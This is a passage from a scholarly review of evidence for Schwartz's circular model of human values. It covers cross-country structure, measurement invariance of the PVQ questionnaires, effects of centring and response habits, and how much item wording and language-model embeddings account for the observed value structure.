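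*The structural organization of human values* (Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz, 2011), the published version of this work, concludes that the circle held across countries and over time. It also repeats, with a different questionnaire and different samples, the finding that more developed societies had fewer departures from the circle and a sharper contrast between growth and protection.

### Eight clusters of studies

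The most comprehensive test produced much more mixed results. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) collected 318 correlation matrices from 88 studies, counting the European Social Survey as one study. The matrices covered 251,239 people in 65 countries, and each contained the 45 correlations among the ten values in one sample.

Steinmetz and colleagues first sorted the 318 matrices into eight clusters with similar correlations, because averaging them all would have hidden their differences. They then used a program that places the values at the angles around a circle that best reproduce a cluster's correlations. A good RMSEA means only that some circle fits, so they judged separately whether the values followed Schwartz's order. The last column gives the lowest correlation between opposite points on the fitted circle, after correcting for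 measurement error.

| Cluster (main source of its samples) | Matrices | RMSEA | Match to the predicted order | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin European and Latin American students | 47 | .046 | Very good | −.11 |
| German-speaking and Nordic countries, European Social Survey | 50 | .057 | Good | −.20 |
| Latin European and English-speaking countries, mixed samples | 54 | .000 | Good | .04 |
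| Nordic students | 36 | Not available | Good | −1.00 |
| European studies outside the European Social Survey | 35 | .094 | Good | −.03 |
| English-speaking and Latin American countries, mostly SVS | 17 | .038 | Bad | .62 |
| Eastern Europe, European Social Survey | 43 | .080 | Very bad | .11 |
| No dominant region | 36 | .092 | Very bad | .32 |

Only the first three clusters had both a good fit and an adequate match to the theory. They contain 151 of the 318 matrices and nearly half of the people. Two of these clusters still departed slightly from the theory's order, with self-direction falling between hedonism and stimulation, although the three values were so close together that their order was uncertain.

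A good fit alone is not enough to confirm the Schwartz circle. In the cluster of mostly SVS studies, the RMSEA was excellent, but all ten values fell within one half of the circle. All the values correlated positively with one another, probably because some respondents gave high ratings throughout and others gave low ones.

In the two worst clusters, the values formed two groups, one of openness to change and self-enhancement and the other of conservation and self-transcendence. One of these clusters consists almost entirely of Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey, a survey in which Bilsky and Janik had found mostly good circles. The other cluster has matrices from every region, including seven of the eight from sub-Saharan Africa.

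Steinmetz and colleagues grouped the matrices by their correlations, and samples from one region often ended up in different clusters, so the clusters do not correspond to world cultures. The studies were also mostly European, with only eight matrices from sub-Saharan Africa and about a dozen from East Asia. Substantial differences remained within most clusters, so a cluster's single set of angles may not describe its samples well.

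Some of the differences could reflect how the original researchers processed their data. Steinmetz and colleagues recorded the questionnaire, region and type of sample, but not whether a study had centred its ratings. Centring lowers correlations, and 27 of the 45 correlations in the cluster of Nordic students were negative. Centring could therefore explain the extreme figure of −1.00 better than any characteristic of Nordic students.

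Even with these reservations, the results show that the full circle does not appear in every sample tested. It describes many samples well, but those it describes badly come from more than one culture and more than one questionnaire.

### From a circle to an ellipse

The two-group pattern would appear if the circle were squashed along one diagonal. The theory has two diagonal contrasts, one between growth and protection and the other between a personal focus (openness to change and self-enhancement) and a social focus (conservation and self-transcendence). These diagonals are at right angles, and the values form a circle only if both contrasts are equally strong.

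Allowing the diagonals to differ in strength turns the cosine formula into

$$r = a + p \cos\alpha \cos\beta + g \sin\alpha \sin\beta$$

where *α* and *β* are the positions of the two values, measured from the personal end of the personal–social diagonal. The strength of that diagonal is *p*, and the strength of the growth–protection diagonal is *g*. If *p* and *g* both equal *b*, the formula reduces to the original one. As *g* shrinks, the circle flattens into an ellipse and eventually into a line. The table shows what happens to the higher-order values when *a* is 0, *p* stays at 0.5 and *g* falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

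| Pair | Circle | Flattened ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change and conservation | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Self-enhancement and self-transcendence | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | 0 | 0.2 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | 0 | 0.2 |
| Openness to change and self-transcendence | 0 | −0.2 |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | 0 | −0.2 |

In the ellipse, the two main oppositions have the lowest correlations, so a map based on the order of correlations can still show a complete circle, even though openness to change conflicts with self-transcendence almost as much as with conservation. This may partly explain why Bilsky and Janik's maps looked better than Steinmetz and colleagues' clusters.

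Strack and Dobewall (2012) measured this flattening directly in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*. They fitted a three-part factor model to 98 samples from 33 countries, drawn from four rounds of the European Social Survey. The parts were a general tendency to give high or low ratings, the personal–social diagonal and the growth–protection diagonal. They fixed each item's position on the circle in advance and estimated only how much variance belonged to each part.

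The growth–protection diagonal accounted for anywhere from 22% of the variance (Austria, 2002) to 2% (Turkey, 2008). For items lying exactly on that diagonal, the model implies that the correlation between two items at the same end is higher than the correlation between two at opposite ends by twice the diagonal's share of the variance, or .44 in the Austrian sample and .04 in the Turkish one. The diagonal accounted for less than 5% of the variance in nine samples, from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. The personal–social diagonal accounted for at least 10% in every sample.

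Strack and Dobewall also built an index of development from income per person, insecure employment, women's share of seats in parliament, broadband subscriptions and research jobs. Within survey rounds, the index correlated at .76 with the strength of the growth–protection diagonal, but it had no such link with the personal–social diagonal. They conclude that, of the two contrasts, only the one between personal and social values is universal.

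Their model takes the items' positions from all the countries combined. If Turkish respondents differed along a second dimension that pointed in another direction, the model would miss it and make the Turkish structure look flatter than it was. With an average RMSEA of .078, the model may also miss other structure. But Steinmetz and colleagues estimated the angles freely and found the same two groups of values in Eastern Europe. They used the same survey, the European Social Survey, so the cluster with most of the African samples is better independent support, because few of those samples came from that survey.

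The earlier studies also contain more evidence of flattening than their conclusions suggest. Fontaine and colleagues centred each person's ratings, averaged them separately for 11 growth items and 15 protection items, and correlated the two averages in each sample. Strack and Dobewall report that the correlations ranged from about −.7 to −.2. All are negative, which seems to show that growth and protection conflict everywhere to some degree.

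But centring makes such correlations negative even where no conflict exists. If ratings of 55 items were independent and equally variable, the two averages would correlate at about −.31 after centring. Under the same assumptions, the correlation would be about −.40 in the 2011 study of the European Social Survey, which used five growth items and seven protection items out of 21. The weakest correlations that study found were around −.4. These baselines are rough because real items are not independent, but centring alone may produce the apparent conflict in the least developed countries.

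### Why development might matter

Chance probably doesn't explain a relation this strong, which appears in separate sets of samples and with two questionnaires. Bilsky and Janik raise the possibility that some versions of the PVQ were poorly adapted, and translation errors could explain individual cases, such as the recurring reversal in Portugal. But such errors could explain the overall relation only if, across many languages, they were worse in poorer countries and weakened one diagonal without weakening the other.

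The South African and Ugandan results suggest that the choice of questionnaire also matters. Steinmetz and colleagues found that the SVS was used more often in clusters that fit the theory poorly. But differences between questionnaires can't explain the European findings, because everyone in the European Social Survey answered the same short PVQ.

Education is a more plausible explanation. People with little schooling, or little experience of surveys, may give similar ratings to most items, which hides the finer distinctions among values. Fontaine and colleagues considered this possibility, and Strack and Dobewall found that the tendency to rate all items high or all items low was stronger in less developed countries. This tendency accounted for 32% of the variance in Turkey in 2008, compared with 12% in Belgium in 2006.

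Two results suggest that education and answering habits are not the full explanation. Fontaine and colleagues found the link with development among teachers, who are well educated everywhere, and it was stronger among them than among students. The strength of the personal–social diagonal was also almost unrelated to the tendency to answer indiscriminately. If indiscriminate answers simply obscured everything else, both diagonals should have weakened together.

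Another possibility is that people in less developed countries differ less from one another on growth and protection. If nearly everyone considers security and tradition very important, their answers vary too little to correlate strongly, whatever conflicts people experience. Strack and Dobewall's data fit this well. The growth–protection diagonal tended to be weaker in countries where the average respondent was closer to the protection end (r = .81), and once Strack and Dobewall controlled for that average, the development index explained almost nothing more.

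This makes the finding less damaging to Schwartz's theory. Two people in Ukraine might each feel torn between safety and independence, but if both choose safety, their answers will not show the conflict. However, both measures came from the same answers, and a questionnaire with too few response options at the top of its scale could produce the same relation.

The structure itself may also differ between societies. Fontaine and colleagues suggest that people in agricultural and industrial economies less often have to choose between personal growth and security. According to Strack and Dobewall, Fischer and colleagues argue that people with few resources may understand the same value differently. For example, protecting nature might mean protecting their own water and health, which would bring it closer to security. Strack and Dobewall suggest that the second dimension may emerge as societies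 develop, which would make the full circle partly a product of modern life.

The existing data can't show which of these explanations is right, because wealth, schooling, democracy and familiarity with surveys tend to rise together across countries, and most of the European countries with the flattest structures also have a communist past. Comparing people with more and less schooling in the same country would help separate the effect of education from that of national development. A combination of answering habits and a real lack of variation seems most likely, because the data directly support both.

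### Oppositions or exact order?

The oppositions among the higher-order values are much better supported than the exact order of the ten values around the circle. Schwartz found each opposition in at least 94 of his 97 samples, but the exact order in only 10. In the European Social Survey, neighbouring values merged or changed places in many countries, but opposite values did not. The proposed order is still a good approximation, and some departures from it are due to chance or to boundaries between values that Schwartz drew for convenience.

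In the flattened samples, openness to change still conflicts with conservation, and self-enhancement with self-transcendence, but these are almost the same conflict. People in these samples who value independence also tend to value success and power, and those who value tradition also tend to value helping others. The contrast between a personal and a social focus appears more widely than any other part of the circle, so it is the part that writers in very different countries are most likely to share.

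## Whether the separate Schwartz values can be measured and compared across countries

Comparing how much Poles and Swedes value tradition requires a score that measures tradition rather than neighboring values, and that means the same thing in both countries. Finding the broad oppositions of Schwartz's circle in both countries does not guarantee that the score meets either requirement.

Neighbouring values are hard to separate because Schwartz's theory defines them as overlapping. If ten values were evenly spaced around a circle, and the correlation between any two were the cosine of the angle between them, neighbours would correlate at .81 even if researchers could measure them perfectly. This overlap is a problem in a standard factor model, but not in a map that places similar values close together.

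### Seven values out of ten

The PVQ-21, the short questionnaire in the European Social Survey, measures most values with only two items, and the two may be only loosely related. For example, one tradition item is about being modest and the other is about following customs.

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing values back in*, analysed answers from representative samples in 20 countries. They could distinguish only seven values, after merging conformity with tradition, benevolence with universalism, and power with achievement. Each merged pair belongs to a single higher-order value, so merging did not affect the oppositions across the circle. The seven values had equal loadings across the countries (metric invariance) but not equal intercepts (scalar invariance), so Davidov and colleagues accept comparisons of averages only within subsets of countries where the intercepts match.

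Even the equal loadings depended on which countries were included. Across 25 countries in the survey's next round, the model failed at both the configural and metric levels, and metric invariance held only after researchers reduced the set to 14 countries. Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale?*, questioned whether merging values was meaningful and proposed an alternative.

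The 40-item PVQ did better than the PVQ-21. In Poland and Germany, it reached scalar invariance for every value except stimulation, and Cieciuch and colleagues report that researchers attribute its advantage to the number of items. But a longer questionnaire can pass more often without having better items, because partial invariance requires only two matching items per value. If a value has two items, both must match, but if it has four, any one of six possible pairs is enough.

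### Nineteen narrower values

Dividing the circle into nineteen values can help separate them, even though evenly spaced neighbours would correlate at about .95 based on position alone, because items can share more than their position on the circle. For example, items about protecting nature share a subject that items about tolerance lack, although both belong to universalism, and a factor model can detect this. Narrower values also allow more uniform items. Humility is now a value of its own, so modesty no longer has to stand in for tradition.

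Schwartz and his colleagues also reduced each item to a single sentence, so respondents no longer had to react to two statements at once. They worded every item in terms of importance, whereas earlier versions had also referred to desires and feelings.

In a first trial in eight countries, researchers dropped nine weak items and found all nineteen factors. The loadings were mostly equal across countries. Scalar invariance failed in all eight countries for seven values, including tradition and both kinds of conformity.

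### The test in 49 groups

Further revisions led to the current questionnaire, the PVQ-RR. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested 32 language versions of it on 53,472 people in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. Schwartz had given the questionnaire to researchers around the world on condition that they shared their data. Most used convenience samples. Sample sizes ranged from 226 Romanians to 6,867 Americans, and average ages from 19 in Costa Rica to 46 in South Africa.

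Schwartz and Cieciuch counted a value as reliably measured if its internal consistency, or Cronbach's alpha, was above .60. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r̄*, the standardized version of alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

With three items per value, alpha reaches .60 when the items correlate at .33 on average. Fifteen of the nineteen values passed in at least 41 groups. Of the other four, autonomy of thought passed in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in only four. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that humility can't be measured much better, because it combines self-restraint with putting others first, and a few similar items can't capture both.

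The average alpha was .70 for the nineteen values, compared with .57 for the ten values of the PVQ-21. Most of that gain probably comes from having a third item. An alpha of .57 with two items implies an average correlation between items of about .40, and an alpha of .70 with three items implies about .44, so the items for the narrower values are only slightly more uniform.

Schwartz and Cieciuch checked whether people distinguish the values by fitting four factor models in each of the 49 groups, one for each higher-order value. The table shows how many groups met each cutoff.

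| Model | CFI above .90 | RMSEA below .08 | SRMR below .06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence, with humility (six values) | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| Openness to change, with hedonism (four values) | 44 | 43 | 44 |
| Conservation, with face (six values) | 42 | 47 | 41 |
| Self-enhancement (three values) | 38 | 22 | 36 |

These results are good, but the CFI cutoff of .90 is more lenient than the usual .95. Schwartz and Cieciuch also treat an acceptable fit as evidence that the values are distinct, but a model with separate factors can fit well even if two of them correlate at .95. Comparing the separate-factor model with one that merges neighbouring values would be a stronger test. In Ghana, for example, a model with six moral foundations fitted the MFQ-2 answers well, but a model with one broad factor fitted them nearly as well.

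The self-enhancement model, which covers achievement and two kinds of power, met all three cutoffs in only 22 groups. Part of the poor fit may be due to the model's size, since it has nine items and the RMSEA tends to look worse for small models. But the model also fitted worse in less developed countries. Its CFI correlated at .55 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people facing scarcity have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest.

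The model fit in every group only after it was adjusted separately in each group where it had failed. One adjustment, made in 13 groups, let the errors of two achievement items correlate, because being ambitious and being successful are so similar in meaning. Such adjustments help identify problematic items, but the adjusted models must be tested on new data before they can count as confirmed.

Schwartz and Cieciuch then tested invariance across all 49 groups at once, so their result shows whether it held for the whole set, not what share of the groups passed. The table gives the CFI at each level of invariance.

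| Model | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | .953 | .947 | .877 |
| Openness to change | .941 | .930 | .823 |
| Conservation | .940 | .933 | .865 |
| Self-enhancement | .941 | .923 | .803 |

They accept metric invariance for the first three models, although the CFI drop of .011 for openness to change is just over their limit of .01. The self-enhancement model failed even at the configural level because of its RMSEA, but came close to metric invariance after they let two pairs of errors correlate. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by .068 to .120, so scalar invariance clearly failed for all four models. Scalar invariance may still hold in smaller sets of countries, which they did not test.

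The circular order of the values held up better, and all nineteen values were in the predicted order on a map of the pooled answers. Schwartz and Cieciuch compared each group's map with the pooled map using Tucker's phi, a measure of similarity. All 49 groups scored above .90 on the dimension from personal to social values. On the dimension from growth to protection, 40 groups scored above .90, but Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below .85. The match on this second dimension tended to be closer in more developed countries (r = .48), so the flattening found with older questionnaires also appears with a newer one and outside Europe.

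Better items seem to have removed some of the earlier misfit. When Schwartz and Cieciuch combined the nineteen values into the original ten, the average phi was .953, compared with .525 in an earlier analysis of SVS answers from 53 samples of teachers. However, the two analyses used different samples as well as different questionnaires.

### Values out of place in China

Separate models for each higher-order value can't show whether a value has moved to another part of the circle, which seems to have happened in China. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. The four models had CFIs between .908 and .958, and self-enhancement again had the worst RMSEA. The map kept the two main oppositions, but the two benevolence values, dependability and caring, were on opposite sides, with dependability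 between self-enhancement and conservation. The self-transcendence model, which includes both, still had a CFI of .931.

Wang and colleagues explain this culturally, saying that people in China see being trustworthy as both a condition of success and a duty that comes with one's role. An earlier Chinese study with an older version of the questionnaire also found that dependability was closely related to achievement, so a single translation error is unlikely to fully explain the result. But the dependability items were only weakly related to each other (alpha of .55), and one badly chosen item could have affected the result.

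Both security values were also close to universalism. Wang and colleagues link this closeness to collectivism, but it is not entirely specific to China. On the map of all 49 groups, societal security lay nearer the centre than other values because it correlated with universalism more than the theory predicts.

In the Chinese data, requiring equal intercepts for men and women barely changed the CFI, but requiring them across seven age groups lowered it by .024 to .032. Scalar invariance thus failed across age groups even within a single country and language. Some of the differences between the 49 groups may therefore be differences between students and middle-aged people.

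The overall Chinese map mostly describes adolescents, because more than half of the respondents with a recorded age and sex were under 18. The oldest group matched the map poorly, but it had only 91 people.

### What relaxing exact equality changes

All nineteen values passed Cieciuch and colleagues' approximate test, which allowed most intercepts to differ by up to about 0.2 points on the six-point answer scale. If three items differ independently, their errors partly cancel, and their average would usually be off by no more than about 0.12. Whether that matters depends on how far apart the countries' scores are. In the 49-group study, the middle half of the groups lay within 0.15 points of one another on personal security, so an error of 0.12 could reorder many of them. On tradition, the middle half spanned 0.61 points, so the same error would matter much less. These spreads may themselves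 include some bias, since the groups lacked scalar invariance.

A value can also pass overall even though a particular comparison is doubtful. Autonomy of thought passed, but the intercept of its creativity item differed by more than expected in Finland and Poland. Anyone comparing those two countries should check that item before relying on the averages.

Requiring measurement parameters to be only approximately equal across countries did not solve the problem for the European Social Survey. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2018), in *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, analysed PVQ-21 answers from 274,447 people in 15 countries over six rounds. They tested the four higher-order values, which are easier to measure than the separate values. Openness to change and self-enhancement reached approximate invariance in almost every round, but self-transcendence and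 conservation reached it only in some of the countries.

### Why a review recommends the PVQ-21

In a 2026 review, Sheppard and colleagues found no personality instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures, but they credit the PVQ-21 with partial scalar invariance and recommend it for measuring personal values. Their evidence is of a different kind from the European Social Survey results, which it seems to contradict.

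The review bases its conclusion about invariance on one study of students in China, Germany and Russia, which found partial scalar invariance for self-transcendence, self-enhancement and conservation, but only metric invariance for openness to change. Davidov and colleagues had tested seven narrower values in 20 countries. Scalar invariance could fail in that test and still hold partially, with some items allowed to differ, for three broader values in three countries.

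The evidence does not support, as a general rule, Sheppard and colleagues' conclusion that cultures can be compared on every higher-order value except openness to change. In the 15-country study, openness to change was one of the two most comparable values, while self-transcendence and conservation were less comparable. The two studies used different methods, but they also covered different countries, and a value that is comparable across one set of countries may not be across another.

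The review also does not rate the newest questionnaire, the PVQ-RR. It rates the 40-item PVQ below the PVQ-21 because the longer form had only partial metric invariance across 14 countries. But the longer form had done better than the PVQ-21 in Poland and Germany, which again suggests that the number and choice of countries matter as much as the questionnaire.

### Comparing relations and averages

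Researchers can use the PVQ-RR to compare how values relate to each other, such as whether caring and tolerance correlate more strongly in one country than in another. Comparisons involving self-enhancement need more care because it did not quite reach metric invariance.

Unreliable scores can still distort such comparisons. Suppose humility has a true correlation of .50 with a perfectly measured outcome in two countries, but its scale has a reliability of .75 in one and .45 in the other. Random measurement error would lower the observed correlations to about .43 and .34, since each equals the true correlation times the square root of the scale's reliability. Researchers can correct for this with factor models, but not by simply averaging the items.

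Comparing countries' average scores is riskier. Sheppard and colleagues cite a study of 19 countries in which country accounted for only about 4% of the differences in people's value ratings. When countries differ so little, a slight difference in how people interpret a survey item can change how the countries rank.

Metric invariance is not enough for comparing value hierarchies (the order of importance within each country), though Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest it is. Intercepts also affect that order, so if people in one country agree more readily with the tradition items for reasons unrelated to how much they value tradition, tradition will rank higher there.

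The choice of items can also change a value's rank within one country. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (2025) compared Dutch results from several questionnaires, including an older list of abstract values by Milton Rokeach. A circle of eight values built from Rokeach's list closely matched the PVQ-21 circle, with a congruence of .97. The rankings were also similar, except that self-direction ranked higher in the PVQ-21 because of one popular item about making one's own decisions and being free.

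Large gaps between values are more trustworthy than small ones. Across the 49 groups, the two power values had typical scores of about −1.3 and −1.4 after centring, well below tradition (−0.7) and all the other values. In China, power came last in both the earlier study and the 2025 test, but the rest of the order was much less stable. For example, conformity to rules ranked first in the earlier study and fourteenth in the 2025 test.

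## How much of the structure comes from questionnaires and language

Two questionnaire scores can correlate for reasons that have little to do with values. Some respondents habitually give high or low answers, which changes the correlations, as does centring the ratings. Similarly worded items also correlate because they mean similar things. Any of these effects could create an apparent value structure or hide a real one.

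### Centring

Schwartz recommends centring because he thinks behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so a value's relative importance matters more than its raw rating. Centring also removes the effect of any habit of rating everything high. But a person's centred scores always add to zero, so when one is higher, the others must on average be lower. This makes even unrelated values correlate negatively.

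Suppose people rate *k* values, and the ratings are unrelated and all have a variance of σ². A person's average rating then has a variance of σ²/*k*, which is also its covariance with each single rating. Subtracting the average from every rating gives

$$\text{variance} = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) \qquad \text{covariance} = -\frac{\sigma^2}{k} \qquad r = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

With ten values, every pair therefore correlates at −.11 after centring. The correlation is −.06 with nineteen values and would be −.20 with six moral foundations. These results are the same if the raw ratings all correlate at .3, because centring removes whatever they all share.

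So a correlation of −.11 between power and benevolence in centred data isn't evidence that they conflict. But centring gives every pair the same −.11, so it can't explain why a map would put power next to achievement rather than next to benevolence. In real data, centring lowers some correlations more than others, because values that correlate more strongly with the rest lose more, but centring alone still can't produce Schwartz's circle.

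Centring can make the conflicts between values look much stronger, though. If ten values are evenly spaced around a circle and their correlations follow a cosine curve, from .70 between neighbours to −.20 between opposites, centring lowers these two correlations to .56 and −.76.

*Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) compared raw and centred ratings in six samples. The last two columns show the stress, or misfit, of a map that forces the ten values onto a perfect circle.

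| Sample | People | Raw correlations above zero | Lowest raw correlation | Stress, raw | Stress, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British psychology students | 327 | 100% | .05 | .195 | .155 |
| British students, various subjects | 69 | 89% | −.16 | .165 | .106 |
| British residents | 2,261 | 96% | −.03 | .082 | .070 |
| American adults | 151 | 76% | −.24 | .076 | .059 |
| Iranian students | 75 | 89% | −.33 | .229 | .153 |
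| European Social Survey, 29 countries | 54,673 | 98% | −.04 | .101 | .045 |

The maps supported Schwartz's circle for both kinds of rating. However, the raw ratings showed little direct opposition between values. In the European sample, the most strongly opposed pair correlated at only −.04.

Centring made the circle rounder in every sample but did not make the maps more accurate. When the values could take any position, raw ratings gave lower stress, meaning a better fit, in all six samples. Borg and Bardi had expected the opposite.

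### Habits of answering

People's average ratings correlated almost perfectly with the main dimension along which their answers differed (r = .98 or higher). That dimension accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance, so it matters whether it reflects a habit of giving high or low ratings or something about people's values.

Borg and Bardi think a person's average rating may partly reflect how strongly values guide their life. In the European sample, people with higher average ratings felt more positive about themselves (r = .24), had a stronger sense of direction (.22) and were more optimistic (.21). Average ratings correlated more weakly with how often people met friends (.09) or attended religious services (.07).

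A habit of agreeing with statements would produce much the same pattern. People answered the questions about optimism and feeling positive by agreeing or disagreeing with favourable statements, but answered those about friends and religious services by reporting how often they did something. The results therefore don't show that the average rating reflects more than this habit.

Such habits can hide a structure. Borg and Bardi cite a personality study by Rammstedt, Goldberg and Borg in which the raw answers of people with little schooling did not show the expected five factors. After the researchers corrected for each person's average answer, the factors appeared with "textbook-like clarity".

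The same could happen with moral foundations, because researchers usually don't centre those scores. In a factor model, a habit of giving high ratings can become part of every foundation's factor and make the foundations look more alike than they are. If *h* is the share of an item's variance that comes from the habit, *f* is the share that comes from the foundation, and *ρ* is the true correlation between two foundations, the estimated correlation is

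$$r = \frac{h + f\rho}{h + f}$$

The table combines the lowest and highest shares that Strack and Dobewall estimated for such habits in the European Social Survey with invented figures for the foundations.

| | Weak habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the habit | 12% | 32% |
| Variance from the foundation | 40% | 20% |
| True correlation between foundations | .50 | .50 |
| Estimated correlation | .62 | .81 |

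The foundations are equally distinct in both columns but look nearly interchangeable in the second. In the European data, the habit was stronger in less developed countries (r = −.66 with the development index within survey rounds). If this also holds for moral questionnaires, it could help explain why the foundations form two groups in the United States, while researchers using the MFQ-2 found a single dimension in Türkiye and Ghana.

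A habit of giving high ratings probably does not explain everything. It affects equality items too, yet in Ghana equality was much less closely related to the other five foundations than they were to one another. This may be because the narrowly worded equality items measure their foundation unusually well, so the habit affects them less.

Centring the foundation scores would remove the habit, but it would also remove any real tendency to care more about morality of every kind. It would also make the foundations appear to compete, which is not part of moral foundations theory. A better test would measure the habit separately, with reverse-worded items or questions on unrelated subjects.

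### Similar words, similar answers

*Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) argues that many survey results arise because the statements people respond to overlap in meaning. Someone who says it is very true that today is Monday will also say that tomorrow is Tuesday, and nobody would look for a psychological trait behind that correlation. Similarly, someone who likes working at a company will probably also deny wanting to quit.

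They tested this with two kinds of program that measure how similar sentences are in meaning. One compared words by the contexts they appear in across newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and the other used a dictionary-like database. Neither used any survey answers. Their similarity scores explained 60% to 86% of the variance in response patterns in surveys about leadership, motivation and work, but predicted responses to a personality test poorly. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this exception, because designers of personality tests sometimes avoid items that mean nearly the same thing.

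Factor analysis doesn't protect against this problem. *Respondent Robotics* deleted between 20% and 95% of the real answers to a survey and filled the gaps with answers simulated from the meaning of the items. The factor structure still closely resembled the original when 86% of the answers were simulated, but not when the simulation had no information about meaning.

Newer language models allow a broader test. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan trained a model to predict correlations between questionnaire items from their text alone. They recorded its predictions for 246 items from many areas of psychology, including some from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and then collected answers from Americans online. Across 387 respondents, the predicted and actual correlations between items correlated at .59. For pairs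 of whole scales, the correlation was .84.

These figures partly reflect what the model had learned about people, because Hommel and Arslan had trained it on the correlations among other people's answers. Without that training, the same model reached only .33 for pairs of items. But that probably understates the role of meaning, because this version was bad at recognizing opposites. It rated "I am the life of the party" as about as similar to "I keep in the background" as to "I make friends easily".

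Squaring the two item figures suggests that meaning explains between 11% and 35% of the differences among item correlations, which is substantial but well below the share in the workplace surveys. Accuracy was lowest for attitude items (.34), partly because they correlate only weakly with one another.

### Word meaning and the value circle

Two studies tested values directly. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) turned each of the 57 items of the PVQ-RR into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then compared how similar the nineteen values were in the embeddings with how the values correlated in the answers that Schwartz and Cieciuch had collected in 49 groups.

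The two sets of figures correlated at .74, so the wording of the items explained 55% of the variance in how the values were related. The embeddings also formed a roughly circular map. The humility items, a known weakness of the questionnaire, were about as loosely related in the embeddings (alpha of .46) as in people's answers (.47), which suggests that the problem is largely with the items.

Phrases such as "It is important to him" made all the items look alike. To get negative correlations, Pellert and colleagues had to centre the 57 embeddings by subtracting their average from each one. Unrelated items would then correlate at −.02 by the formula for centring, so this step can't explain the circle.

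Better reasons for caution are that the main results come from the best of five models, and that the models' training data may have included the questionnaire or descriptions of Schwartz's theory from the internet. The map also matched the human one only moderately, with similarity scores (Tucker's phi) of .88 and .82 on its two dimensions. Most of the 49 human groups matched the pooled map more closely than that.

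People produce a similar map when they judge only what values mean. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 1,086 people in the UK and Brazil. In the first, 109 students rated how similar 16 values were to one another, pair by pair, and were not asked how important any of them was. In other studies, people sorted values into piles or arranged them in space. The results broadly matched Schwartz's circle, although one task gave people Schwartz's two dimensions in advance.

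This doesn't prove that people rate values according to their meaning. Coelho and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people gave two values only slightly closer importance ratings when they considered them similar in meaning (r = −.26 between similarity and the gap in ratings). Values that seem similar in meaning can also conflict as motives. A doctor who earns money to save lives might see wealth as similar to helpfulness but still find that the two sometimes conflict.

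But in most cases meaning and motive are hard to separate, since people partly learn what "power" and "wealth" mean by seeing who pursues them and why. Schwartz's theory also implies that values with similar goals should have similar meanings. The overlap is therefore more of a problem for researchers who treat the circle as independent evidence about motives than for the circle itself.

Wording also affects what researchers can conclude from replications. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* argues that when the meaning of the items determines how answers correlate, surveys may miss cultural differences. If 32 translations of the PVQ-RR preserve the meaning of its items, they should also preserve some of the circular structure, whatever people in each country care about.

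Word meaning may explain much of what different populations have in common, but it doesn't easily explain why the same sentences produce flattened circles in less developed countries. Translation could explain some of the variation, but Fontaine and colleagues also found differences between students and teachers, who presumably read the same translation in each country.

The MFQ-2 has not been tested as directly, but its factors also show signs of being influenced by item wording. A few similarly worded items dominate the purity and loyalty factors, as we would expect if wording shaped people's answers. Some of the improvement over the MFQ-1 may therefore come from items within each scale being worded more alike.

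*Value Faces* (2026) avoided questionnaires by using a system that scores the values people show in their conversations. Neighbouring values correlated at .26 on average and opposite values at −.17, with a steady decline in between. Normalizing each participant's scores may have lowered the correlations, but it would not explain their order.

Wording can still influence such results. According to *COMPASS 2.0* (2026), when software compares people's speech with questionnaire items, similarly worded items match the same speech whatever the speaker feels. In two sets of interviews scored with mental health questionnaires, the patterns in the scores followed the wording of the items more closely than they followed people's own answers. Software that scores values could have the same problem.

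### Does the circle exist within one person?

Correlations across people don't show that any individual finds two values hard to combine. Suppose some families teach their children to admire wealth and others teach them to admire kindness. Power and benevolence would then correlate negatively across the population, even if nobody ever had to choose between them.

Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017), in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, addressed this question with unfolding, which puts people and values on the same map. Each person is placed close to the values they rate highly and far from those they rate low. Someone close to benevolence should also rate universalism fairly high and power low. A person who cares only about power and benevolence would fit badly, because these values are opposites and the point midway between them is the centre of the circle,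 which is equally close to every value.

Borg, Bardi and Schwartz used centred ratings from the first five samples in the table of Borg and Bardi's results. The values formed a circle in all five samples, and most individuals' ratings fitted it well. The researchers conclude that the circle exists within individuals.

This goes further than correlations across people, but the software estimated one set of positions for the values from everyone's ratings, rather than a separate circle for each person. The result therefore shows that most people's priorities are compatible with a common circle.

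Unfolding can also produce a circle too easily. Borg and Bardi point out that when all the distances between people and values are large, the software tends to put the values in a ring with the people bunched in the middle. Centring makes this more likely because it shifts all the ratings away from the top of the scale. But centring would not put the values in the right order, and Borg and Bardi also found the circle in raw ratings, though they needed a third dimension, which mostly separated people with high average ratings from those with low ones.

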